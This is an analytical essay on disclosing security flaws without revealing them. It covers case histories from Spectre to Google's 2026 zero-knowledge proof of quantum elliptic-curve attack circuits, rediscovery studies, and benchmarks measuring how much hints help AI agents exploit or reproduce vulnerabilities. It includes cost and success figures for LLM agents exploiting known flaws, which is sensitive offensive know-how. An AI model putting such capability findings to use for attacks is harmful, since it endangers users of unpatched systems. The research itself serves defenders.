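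On January 2 the technology news site The Register reported that Intel's processors had a serious flaw. By the next day a doctoral student in Amsterdam had a program that could read kernel memory, according to an update to The Register's *Kernel-memory-leaking Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018). Google published that day, six days earlier than planned, and Horn (2018) described the attacks in full. Google said in *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) that it published early because press reports and speculation had increased the risk of exploitation. Several groups already had working attacks, so further secrecy would have protected little and mainly kept ordinary administrators from understanding the problem.

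The secret had lasted 216 days, a remarkably long time given how many people knew. Willison (2018) was surprised that it stayed secret until a week before the planned date.

Defenders had very different experiences of those 216 days. Google had already updated its own systems. Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter that significant protections were available and in place when the details leaked. The Taipei Times described unready patches and a frantic day and night of preparing statements. Both accounts can be true of different companies, but on January 4 Intel itself was still promising updates for 90% of its recent processors by the end of the following week. The US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the public announcement.

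Intel argued that telling operators of power grids and hospitals earlier would not have produced fixes sooner and would have made leaks more likely. The model favors silence on the same grounds when defenders have no remedy. This argument is less convincing for the last weeks of the embargo, when fixes existed and operators could have prepared to test and install them. An official notice in December, with a date and a warning that the patches might slow machines down, would have revealed little to people already reading the Linux changes.

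### What happened after Spectre had a name

Spectre is a clear example of an attack class because the underlying weakness is speculation, which processors rely on for speed. Google announced three variants on the first day and stated that no single fix addressed them all. It also warned that its list of protected products covered only the ways of exploiting the flaw known at the time.

In *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, Schneier expected researchers, intelligence agencies and criminals to start searching processors for flaws now that they knew it was worthwhile. In November 2018, he reported in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* that several variants had appeared that year and that researchers had just found seven more through a systematic search. In 2019, *Bypassing KPTI Using The Speculative Behavior Of The SWAPGS Instruction* demonstrated a variant that bypassed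 every existing protection, including page-table isolation, the descendant of KAISER that had revealed Meltdown's existence.

With Spectre, the exposure window partly reopened each time someone found another variant. Each new search was also easier to justify than the first. The Graz team had neglected the idea for a year because it seemed impossible, but the January 2018 disclosure showed that it was possible. A vaguer announcement would have had much the same effect, as long as people believed it.

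Yet years later, there is still very little public evidence that criminals have used these flaws. Intel told Congress in January 2018 that it had seen no indication that anyone had exploited them. The discoverers said they did not know whether anyone had, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Microprocessor Flaws Affect Nearly Every Machine*.

One reason is that the attacks are awkward to carry out. The attacker first has to get a program running on the target machine, and an attacker who can do that often has easier ways to steal data. The attacks are also slow. One of Horn's demonstrations targeted one specific version of the software and needed 10 to 30 minutes of preparation. After that, a customer's virtual machine on a shared computer could read the host's memory at about 1,500 bytes a second, or a gigabyte in about eight days. The most obvious targets were cloud companies, where strangers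 run programs on the same hardware, and the largest had been working on fixes for months.

The lack of documented attacks is weaker evidence than it would be for most flaws, because reading memory does no damage that a victim would notice. A spy agency could have used Spectre successfully without anyone finding out. But the record suggests that naming this class of flaw did not lead to a wave of ordinary crime, even though the full details and demonstration code were public.

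### Warnings that got the severity wrong

A large share of the internet's servers use the OpenSSL library for encryption. On October 25, 2022, its developers announced that version 3.0.7, due on November 1, would fix a critical flaw, but they gave no details. Critical was their highest severity rating, and they had hardly ever used it. Security teams spent the week finding which of their systems ran version 3.0, and many people expected another Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that exposed passwords and keys across the web in 2014.

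The details stayed secret until the patch came out. By then the developers had lowered the rating to high, because organisations that tested the flaw had reported that protections on common systems made a takeover unlikely. There turned out to be two flaws, both in the code that checks email addresses in security certificates. The developers knew of no attacks. Most servers still ran an older, unaffected version, because version 3.0 was only about a year old.

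The warning partly succeeded. It gave attackers almost no useful information, the patch arrived on the promised day, and many organisations ended up with a list of where they used OpenSSL. But making that list took a week of emergency work, and some organisations were probably slower to respond to the next critical notice.

The warning about CUPS, the printing software on most Linux computers, was much worse. On September 23, 2024, the researcher Simone Margaritelli posted on X that an attacker without a password could run code on "all GNU/Linux systems", that the flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and that details would follow in less than two weeks. The post didn't name the program or anything administrators could do, so they spent three days alarmed and without a remedy. Then someone leaked the confidential report, and Margaritelli published the details on September 26, before most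 Linux distributions had patches ready.

The details were less alarming than the announcement. An attacker could add a fake printer to a computer over the network, but only if a particular printing service was running and reachable, and the malicious code ran only when someone printed to the fake printer. Many servers did not run the service, and administrators could protect the rest by switching it off. No large wave of attacks followed. Announcing only the danger caused alarm without protecting anyone. Telling administrators to switch off the service would have helped them more than the severity score did, but doing so on September 23 would have revealed which program to examine. Someone in this position probably has to choose between waiting for the patch and publishing the workaround.

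### Project Zero's routine notices

All of these warnings were exceptional, but in July 2025 Project Zero began to publish a notice for every flaw it reports. Willis (2025), the head of the team, explained that each notice appears within about a week of the report and lists the recipient, the affected product, the filing date and the date the 90-day deadline expires. The team withholds technical details, demonstration code and anything else that it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. This is step 2 on the scale of detail, without the advice on what to do.

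The notice is meant to shorten a delay that Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". Suppliers often sell chips or code to manufacturers, which build them into phones. When a supplier fixes a flaw, phone owners are no safer until their manufacturer has added the fix to an update. A manufacturer that sees the notice can ask its supplier about the flaw months before the details come out. Project Zero generally doesn't tell manufacturers privately because it has found that sharing reports under embargo leads to leaks and slower patches.

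Willis says the notices will not help attackers and calls them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The team had already explained why in its 2019 answers. Attackers assume that complex software contains flaws, so p in the model is close to 1 before any notice. Project Zero adds that anyone skilled enough to turn one of its reports into a reliable attack could usually build a similar attack from other flaws, which would make any single hint less useful.

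This argument is persuasive for large products, but less so for small components that few people have examined. Google Project Zero (2026), for example, describes an attack on Google's Pixel 9 phone that required no action by the owner and combined only two flaws, one in an audio decoder made by Dolby and one in a driver named BigWave. One researcher found the BigWave flaw in less than a day and another found the Dolby flaw in less than two days, although each had first spent three or four weeks preparing tools. The public tracker listed both components by name. An attacker with similar tools who read "BigWave" there would have had a good chance of finding the flaw within days. There is no sign that anyone did, but the tracker records fixes and would not show such an attack.

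Willis also concedes that for vendors that do not supply other vendors, a notice brings unwelcome attention over a flaw that only they can fix. Willis considers this acceptable because such vendors now account for a minority of the team's reports. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. One difficulty is that the notices don't give the severity of a flaw, so readers cannot tell an emergency from a minor bug. Another is that Google competes with several of the companies it names.

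Google's own Pixel phones remained vulnerable for months after two flaws were made public, the kind of delay that the notices were meant to shorten. Project Zero reported the Dolby flaw on June 26, 2025, and Dolby produced its first fixes on September 18, but Pixel's engineers said they did not receive them until October 8. Project Zero published the details a week later. Samsung became the first Android manufacturer to patch its phones on November 12. Pixel owners waited until January 5, 2026, 82 days after the details were published. The BigWave flaw was public for more than three months before its fix arrived.

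Project Zero mainly blames poor assessments of severity. Dolby suggested in its advisory that the flaw was a risk mostly in combination with other known Pixel flaws and that it usually crashed the media player. Android rated the flaw moderate, while Samsung rated it critical and patched it sooner. Android has since changed its rules so that similar flaws will be rated critical. Another Pixel flaw, reported in November 2025, was rated high from the start and patched after 71 days, which Google Project Zero (2026) calls an improvement. Better ratings seem to have sped up patching more than the notices did.

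The wider results are inconclusive. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed about 85% of Google Project Zero's reports within 90 days. About a third of the 2025 reports tracked under the new policy took longer. In the 2026 tracker, last updated on November 3, vendors had fixed 54 flaws on time and three late, and had missed the deadline on six more, so about 86% met it. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The 86% figure is somewhat inflated because it includes recent flaws that vendors fixed quickly but leaves out unfixed ones still within their 90 days.

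These numbers also measure the time until a fix is ready rather than the time until users receive it. The tracker lists a fix time of 83 days for the Dolby flaw, but Pixel owners waited 193 days. A separate column is meant to record when the first user's device received protection, but the entry is "unknown" for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws listed for 2026. Nearly all of the 11 known dates belong to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, which deliver updates to users themselves and so have no upstream gap to close. After more than a year, the tracker cannot show whether the policy is achieving its main aim.

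### What the better outcomes had in common

| Case | First public word | Patch | Method public | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | July 8, 2008 | Same day | After 13 days | Possible first attacks after 20 days |
| Meltdown and Spectre | Unexplained patches, autumn 2017 | Partly ready at disclosure | January 3, 2018 | None known at disclosure, few documented since |
| Drupal | March 21, 2018 | After 7 days | After 22 days | Within hours of a public exploit |
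| OpenSSL | October 25, 2022 | After 7 days | After 7 days | None known at release |
| CUPS | September 23, 2024 | Mostly not ready | After 3 days | No large wave |

Early warnings worked best when a patch was available the same day or had a firm release date. The DNS and Drupal warnings preceded real attacks, but both still look like good decisions because people who responded promptly were safe before the attacks began. CUPS saw no comparable attacks, so it would rank best by attack count alone, but its warning looks like a bad decision because nobody could act on it.

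How long a flaw stays secret depends heavily on how much the announcement narrows the search. Naming a large program gave little away in a week, and neither Drupal's nor OpenSSL's flaw became public before its patch. The DNS announcement came with a patch that pointed towards forged replies, and a specialist came close to the answer in 13 days. The Linux changes pointed to one boundary inside the processor. Even with that clue, the people who found the attack were experts who had already considered the idea, while a curious blogger with the same evidence guessed the wrong attack. A finder can therefore judge how much a notice gives away by considering what it would reveal to the few people who have nearly had the idea themselves.

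Severity ratings did harm when they were too high and when they were too low. OpenSSL's high rating caused administrators a week of unnecessary emergency work, while the low ratings of the Dolby flaw left phone owners exposed for months. When the method is secret, administrators have to rely mostly on the rating, which is also the part outsiders are least able to check. OpenSSL's developers corrected their rating only after other organisations had tested the flaw.

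## How much does a hint speed up someone searching for the flaw?

The value of a hint depends on how soon people would have found the flaw without one. Researchers can estimate this by counting rediscoveries.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 serious flaws reported to the developers of Android, OpenSSL, Chrome and Firefox. They counted how many of these a second, unconnected person or team had also reported before the public knew. This measures step 0 on the scale of detail, because nobody had announced anything.

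A second finder also found 12.7% of the flaws. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that figure is based on just two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the records are incomplete. For example, two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credits only one of them.

More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. The method exaggerates this pattern, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so late rediscoveries rarely enter the count. It also misses criminals and spies, who don't report what they find. The true rate of rediscovery is therefore probably higher. But some of the finders may not have been fully independent, because an attention hazard can arise without any official warning. Herr and colleagues note that anyone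 who had followed the researchers Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich for a few months in 2017 would have concluded that Microsoft's malware scanner was worth searching.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND, found much lower rates. It examines 207 exploits, and the flaws behind them, from a private research group codenamed BUSBY. They date from 2002 to 2016 and stand in for what a government might hold. The study divided those years into intervals and calculated what share of the flaws BUSBY still held became public in each interval because someone else found them. The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over all 14 years, it was 40%. This is also step 0, but with even less disclosure than in the first study, where the developers knew about the flaws.

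Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in the samples and questions. BUSBY contained flaws that experts had turned into exploits, while the other sample included any serious flaw that had been reported. Many of the people looking for bugs in Chrome also used similar tools, and Google's own automated testing system counted as a finder. Using a median probably lowered RAND's rate too, because an occasional year in which outsiders find many flaws has little effect on a median. In the same data, flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. If discoveries came at a constant rate, about 13% of the flaws would become public each year, more than twice the rate the study reports.

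As monthly chances, the results range from about 0.5% for BUSBY's flaws to about 7% for Android's in their first three months. A hint can therefore add much more for flaws like BUSBY's, which others might not find for years.

### Attacks before and after publication

Rediscovery rates show when researchers find flaws, but not when attackers use them. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks with honeypots, which are decoy computers without real users, so nearly everyone who connects to one is malicious. They recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to the signatures of attacks on 328 flaws. At any time, each flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched. The published flaws ranged from step 2 to step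 5, because some sources gave only cautious advice and others printed exploit code.

Publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day by one method of estimation and 0.11 by another. The larger estimate seems to contain a mistake. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two periods in January 2003, but the table behind the estimate lists this as an increase of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average effect is about 0.25. Almost all of that effect comes from a steep fall in attacks on secret flaws after the first week, when the average was 2.38 with a standard error of 2.22. The estimate of 0.11 is also small compared with the uncertainty in the figures behind it. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so the study doesn't reliably show how much publication increases them.

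Its findings on timing are more useful. Attackers were using some of the secret flaws an average of 253 days before publication. After publication, the first attack came after an average of 40 days if there was no patch, and 16 days if a patch came out at the same time. These averages are rough because the honeypots recorded only about nine weeks of traffic, but they support the conclusion of Arora and colleagues that patches gave attackers new information.

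Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used far more data, 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms according to their summary for the LSE Business Review. They compared flaws that finders announced publicly at once with flaws that finders first reported privately. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner. They infer that defenders also acted sooner.

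This is good evidence that disclosure speeds up both sides. Early attacks probably do more damage because more computers are still unpatched, so the evidence doesn't show that the two effects cancel out. Immediate disclosure also sped up attacks more when many other flaws came out and security staff were busy. The study compares publishing at once with waiting, so it can't separate the effect of an early warning from that of the details that came with it.

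### Giving an AI agent part of the answer

AI agents, models that use tools and work through a task on their own, allow a cleaner experiment. A researcher can have an agent search for the same flaw twice, once with a hint and once without, and the agent has no memory of the first attempt.

In an early test, an AI agent exploited far more flaws when it had a hint. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws in open-source software. With the standard public description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of them (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). The descriptions named the affected product and the kind of flaw, which is roughly step 3.

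Without a description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of the five. It took about 21 actions per attempt, compared with 24 when it had a description, so it was mostly trying the wrong things rather than giving up much earlier. The agent could also search the web, and a description gave it something to search for, so part of the gain may have come from what other people had written about the flaw.

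*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller differences in how much detail a hint gives. The benchmark contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, an AI agent has to produce an input, such as a damaged image file, that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. The benchmark has four settings, which differ in how much information the agent receives.

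| Level | What the agent receives | Nearest step on the scale of detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code of the vulnerable program | 2, what the flaw affects |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw, with its type, cause and approximate location | 3, the general mechanism |
| 2 | Also a record of which lines of code were running when the program crashed | Between 3 and 4 |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched code | Close to 4, the method |

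GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, so adding a description, with a median length of 24 words, multiplied its success rate by 2.7. Its success rate rose further at levels 2 and 3. The model may have seen some of the older flaws in its training data. Among the 142 flaws that became public after its training data ended, it reproduced five without the description and eight with it. That gain is smaller, but the sample is very small.

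A description multiplied success by 13 in Fang and colleagues' experiment but by less than three in CyberGym, probably mainly because a hint only helps with finding the flaw. Hints are therefore most dangerous for flaws that are hard to find but easy to exploit. Most of the flaws that Fang and colleagues chose were in websites and web software, where an attack can be fairly simple once the attacker knows what to try. In CyberGym, the agent also had to build a file that got past the program's other checks, which was often too hard even with a good description. When the crashing input had to be longer than 100 bytes, agents succeeded only about 10% of the time.

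### What happened as the agents improved

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 920 past flaws. In the harder setting, the agent received only the program and had to find a flaw, produce an input that triggered it, and write a patch. In the easier setting, which is close to step 5, it received a crashing input and the crash record and only had to write the patch. Each attempt was limited to 90 minutes and $10. The table shows how often each model fixed the particular flaw the researchers had in mind.

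| Model | With only the program | With a crashing input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0% | 77.6% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6.5% | 58.5% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.6% | 82.3% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7% | 84.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.5% | 83.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.2% | 87.1% | 4 |

The hint made the three older models 9 to 16 times as successful, but the three newer ones only four or five times as successful. Scores with the hint were already high and had little room to rise, while scores without it at least doubled for each company. The researchers tested the older models on only 615 of the flaws, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is large. Companies have since released stronger models, so the gap has probably narrowed further.

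This experiment measures how much full details help someone *fix* a flaw. They help a lot, which is a good reason to give a crashing input to the program's developers. But the developers can receive it privately, so the result doesn't support publishing it.

None of these experiments tests an existence notice. A public description reveals much more than the fact that a flaw exists, so for an agent already examining the right program on a fixed budget, the gain from a description is an upper limit on the gain from a notice. But even at CyberGym's level 0, the researchers have chosen the right program for the agent, so the results leave out the advantage of learning which of thousands of programs to search. The experiments also keep the budget the same, although the main effect of an existence notice may be to persuade attackers to spend more.

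Shi and colleagues varied the budget for the older models. GPT-5.2-Codex found and fixed some flaw, not necessarily the intended one, in 4.4% of cases with $1 per task and 20.7% with $10. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 4.7% to 22.6%. Ten times the budget produced about five times as many successes. A notice with no technical information could therefore help an attacker as much as a technical hint if it persuaded them to increase a small budget that much.

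However, returns diminish as the budget grows, and trying again doesn't help much. Agents that failed a task usually failed it again because they repeated their mistakes. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a summary of its failed attempts and why they failed, its overall success rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. The search model's constant monthly chance therefore overstates the prospects of an attacker who keeps running the same agent. That attacker would soon need a better model or a better hint.

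### Would others have found the flaw anyway?

Some people conclude from the progress of AI that hints have become more dangerous, because an agent can quickly work out what the finder withheld. Others draw the opposite conclusion, that secrecy has become less useful, because someone else's agent will find the flaw without any hint.

There is good evidence for the first conclusion. Ablon reports that BUSBY's experts developed more than 70% of their exploits within a month. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. Their agents and the newer ones with a 90-minute limit often do comparable work faster. These times are for different tasks, and crashing a program is easier than breaking into it. Still, a defender who counts on having weeks between a detailed description and the first exploit is taking a large risk.

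Agents also let more people use a hint. In 2024, Fang and colleagues estimated that their agent, built with 91 lines of code, cost $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert. Withholding the method will stop fewer unskilled attackers if they can give the description to an agent.

The second conclusion also has some support. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the current versions of 431 open-source projects without hints. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. GPT-5 therefore found 57% of GPT-4.1's flaws, while GPT-4.1 found 18% of GPT-5's. The numbers are small, and two models from one company with the same tools are more likely to find the same flaws. Still, 57% is far above the 12.7% rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues found among people.

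The difference between 57% and 18% matters to anyone deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. Someone who found it with an ordinary model should expect others to find it soon, so secrecy gives little protection. If nobody else has the model, the secret should last longer, but perhaps only until others have one as good.

CyberGym-E2E suggests that different searchers won't always find the same flaw. Without a hint, GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9% of cases but found and fixed the intended flaw in only 22.2%. Usually it had found a different one. So a particular flaw can stay hidden even when agents find some flaw in most cases. This does little to protect the program's users, because an attacker can use whichever flaw they find. Ablon similarly argues that if flaws are very common, disclosing and fixing one may protect people only modestly.

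Both conclusions can be true. In the search model, better AI raises h, the monthly chance of discovery, with or without a hint. Silence therefore delays discovery for less time, and a hint leaves defenders less time to act on the warning. Which effect is larger depends on the flaw. As with Project Zero's notices, a hint helps a searcher less in a big program with many flaws than in a system with few ways in.

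A cipher probably has few weaknesses, but these experiments can't show how much a hint about one would help someone find it. Both CyberGym benchmarks contain only memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs, where a crash proves that the agent has succeeded. An agent that is good at crashing an image viewer may be much better or worse at finding a mathematical attack.

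## Can a discoverer prove that an attack exists without giving it away?

When a warning leaves out the method, people have to take the discoverer's word for it. False and exaggerated warnings are as easy to write as true ones, and readers often can't tell them apart until the details come out. On its first day, Simone Margaritelli's post about CUPS looked just like a warning about a flaw that really did endanger every Linux system. After a few false or exaggerated warnings, administrators may wait for evidence before they act.

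Some people would also gain from a false alarm. Babbush and Neven (2026) point out in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can soon break it may itself be an attack. Vendors, by contrast, have an interest in dismissing real flaws. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) want analysts to be able to prove that a flaw exists when a vendor would otherwise ignore it.

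Evidence that convinces people without revealing the method would help with both problems, but it would also convince attackers. In the search model, a bare notice raises p only as far as people believe it, while a good proof raises p to nearly 1 for everyone who understands it. So a proof is most useful when defenders are holding back because they doubt the attack exists, and attackers would have searched anyway.

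### Three ways to back up a warning

The simplest method is a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file, or make a second file with the same hash. A discoverer writes up the attack, publishes the hash of the write-up and keeps the file private. When the file comes out, anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the published hash.

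A zero-knowledge proof can convince people that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Someone who sees the colours can always tell whether the friend swapped them. A bluffer would be right only half the time, so the chance of bluffing through 20 rounds is about one in a million. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Bischoff dates the idea to the mid-1980s and explains that it works for any proof that someone can verify (*Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, Scientific American, September 2026).

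The third way is older than either. The discoverer shows everything to a few outsiders whom the public trusts, and they vouch for it.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A particular file existed by the date on which others saw its hash | Almost nothing | The file may be worthless, and nobody can tell until it comes out |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A precisely stated claim is true | The claim itself, usually including which system it concerns | The claim may be narrower than the headline, or the proof software may have bugs |
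| Trusted reviewers | Whatever the reviewers checked, to people who trust them | Everything, to the reviewers | Reviewers can leak, make mistakes or depend on the discoverer for money |

Reviewers can give an attack away, as happened with the DNS flaw of 2008. Matasano knew the real details and made them public by confirming a good guess.

Zero-knowledge proofs of ordinary software flaws are still hard to produce, because the proof has to cover everything the program does before it reaches the flaw. Cuéllar and colleagues built a tool that makes this practical for some real programs. It saves work partly by revealing selected information about which parts of the program ran, which gives a hint about the flaw. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, suit the technique better because their rules are already public and exact. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes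 a proof that some hidden series of transactions would, for example, drain an account. The proof makes public only fingerprints of the ledger before and after those transactions.

### What Google proved in March 2026

Most earlier work had tested the idea on known flaws. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing team used it for a new attack on elliptic curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much web traffic.

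This kind of cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. A user picks a secret number, adds a fixed starting point to itself that many times, and publishes the result. A shortcut makes the repeated addition fast, but with 256-bit numbers, no ordinary computer can work back from the published point to the secret number. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could.

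No such computer exists yet. The record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, according to Bischoff. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made up of hundreds of physical qubits. Researchers measure the resources an attack needs in logical qubits, which determine how large the machine has to be, and in Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time. A circuit is the full list of operations in an attack.

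In 2025 Craig Gidney, a member of the team, found a way to add points that cut the resources needed for the attack by about a factor of ten. Gidney had published similar improvements before, but this time there were objections, as Gidney (2026) recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. Gidney puts the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at above 10% but not above 50%. If one arrived that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and the details of the attack might help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish the resources needed and a zero-knowledge proof instead of the details. Gidney had always wanted to publish such a proof, and admits to having been easy to persuade for that reason.

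In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) argue that the resources an attack needs should be public, because people who overestimate them will put off replacing their cryptography. They argue that the circuits should not be, because an attacker could use them as a blueprint. The team had previously published its best circuits in full, including those for breaking RSA, another widely used kind of cryptography, but now considers that imprudent.

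The proof works in five steps:

1. The team wrote a program that simulates a circuit on an ordinary computer. This is possible because point addition just turns one string of ones and zeros into another. A quantum computer is needed only to run it on a great many inputs at once.
2. The program reads the secret circuit and publishes its hash, which ties the proof to one particular circuit.
3. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs. The team can't choose easy ones, because changing anything in the circuit changes all the tests.
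4. It runs the circuit on every input, checks the answers and counts the qubits and gates. If any answer is wrong or a count is over the stated limit, it stops with an error.
5. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs the program. This is software that produces a short proof that a published program ran correctly on some hidden input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that got more than 1% of inputs wrong would have less than a 1 in 10^39 chance of passing all the tests. The chance has to be that small because a cheat could make trivial changes to a bad circuit and retry as often as they liked. Accuracy of 99% is enough because Shor's algorithm still works with a few wrong answers.

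All of this concerns a single point addition. The whole attack uses 28, each with nearly 200,000 extra gates to look up points prepared in advance. For the first circuit in the table, the total is 28 × (2.7 million + 0.2 million), or about 81 million gates, and the paper gives 90 million as a safe upper limit. The lookups also need 16 more qubits.

| Circuit | One point addition (proved) | Whole attack (calculated from it) |
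|---|---|---|
| Fewest qubits | 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates | 1,200 logical qubits, 90 million Toffoli gates |
| Fewest gates | 1,425 logical qubits, 2.1 million Toffoli gates | 1,450 logical qubits, 70 million Toffoli gates |

Later accounts often mix up the two columns. Bischoff says that breaking the cryptography takes 1,175 qubits and "more than two million" gates. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) makes the same mistake in its opening, with slightly different numbers. The error barely changes the qubit count, but it makes the attack look about 30 times quicker than it is.

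The headlines also went beyond the proof in other ways. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, roughly a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates, could find a key in about nine minutes if it did half the work in advance. That is fast enough to steal some Bitcoin payments before the network records them, which takes ten minutes on average. These figures depend on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built at that scale. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof covers neither the hardware nor the rest of the attack, and that Babbush and colleagues do not explain how errors build up over 28 additions. This last gap is probably minor, because if the errors simply add up, at most about 28% of runs would fail, and the attacker could try again.

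Babbush and colleagues name two general techniques that the proof's wording reveals. Experts would have assumed that both were used. The circuit sizes were probably a better hint, because anyone designing such a circuit could learn from them how small it could get.

### A forged proof and an open copy

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that beat Google's on every measure. It attested to a circuit with 1,164 qubits, fewer than half as many total operations as Google's, and no Toffoli gates.

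Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that Keegan Ryan, who led the work, exploited bugs in Google's checking program rather than improving the attack. One bug made the program count zero Toffoli gates in a circuit that had nearly six million. Another let the circuit erase qubits in a way that no quantum computer can. Any expert could see that zero gates was absurd, but the first bug could have supported any number, and someone who wanted to crash the price of Bitcoin could have picked a believable one.

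Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims held up. But the forgery shows that readers of a zero-knowledge proof rely on the people who wrote the checking program, the compiler and the proof system, whereas readers of an ordinary paper rely on experts who have examined the circuit. Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published the checking program and documented it well. If a discoverer kept the checking program secret as well as the attack, outsiders would have nothing to examine. Babbush and colleagues also note that the last stage of their proof relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind they warn about could forge it.

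The secret lasted 63 days, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits*. At the beginning of June, Schrottenloher (2026) published a full design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. According to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits*, the gate-saving version of the whole attack now takes about 58 million gates, down from 64 million.

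Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and wrote that the team had not expected the secret to last the year. Multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of adding points, and months earlier a paper by the team on a different quantum algorithm had included a better way to multiply. Anyone who read that paper with the new announcement in mind could "put two and two together". Keeping the circuits secret for long would have meant also keeping the multiplication method secret, and then anything else that depended on it.

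Gidney gives three more reasons why such secrets don't keep:

- Refusing to share a solution attracts attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, so wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it. The statistician George Dantzig famously solved two open problems after mistaking them for homework.
- A proof tells criminals and governments whom to threaten for the details.

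The first two are the search model's main effects, more searchers and a higher p, and Gidney saw both happen. The third is not in the model, and it would be a serious worry if quantum computers already existed. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly." Only two months earlier, Babbush and Neven had urged other research teams to copy the zero-knowledge approach.

It is less clear that the announcement caused the reproduction. Schrottenloher was already a leading researcher in the field and had recently co-written the paper with the lowest published qubit count for the attack. Trail of Bits also cites a paper by a group in China with a related way to save qubits, which came out only days after Google's announcement, too soon for the group to have started from it. Several experts were apparently close already, so the secret might not have lasted much longer even if Google had said nothing.

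### What did the secrecy buy?

Bischoff argues it backfired. The article says the algorithm "remained secret for only a few days", which is wrong if it refers to Ryan's forgery, because Ryan broke the proof without learning anything about the circuits. But the broader complaint is reasonable, since the team gave up the usual benefits of publication and the secret came out anyway.

If the circuits had stayed secret, the benefit could have been large. An attacker who knew only the older methods would have needed a machine with perhaps 20 times as many physical qubits, and might have taken years longer to build one. But the secrecy could prevent a theft only if it lasted until somebody had a machine able to run the attack, and Google's own deadline for replacing its vulnerable cryptography is 2029. Nobody could have used the circuits during the 63 days they were secret, so the secrecy prevented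 no attacks.

Withholding the circuit had drawbacks, because outsiders can find mistakes in a published circuit and improve it. *Validation of Quantum Elliptic Curve Point Addition Circuits* (2025) reports four inconsistencies found by testing existing designs. Trail of Bits observes that people build most on papers whose methods they can see, and that withholding a method only works if nobody else finds the same improvement. In this case, someone else soon did.

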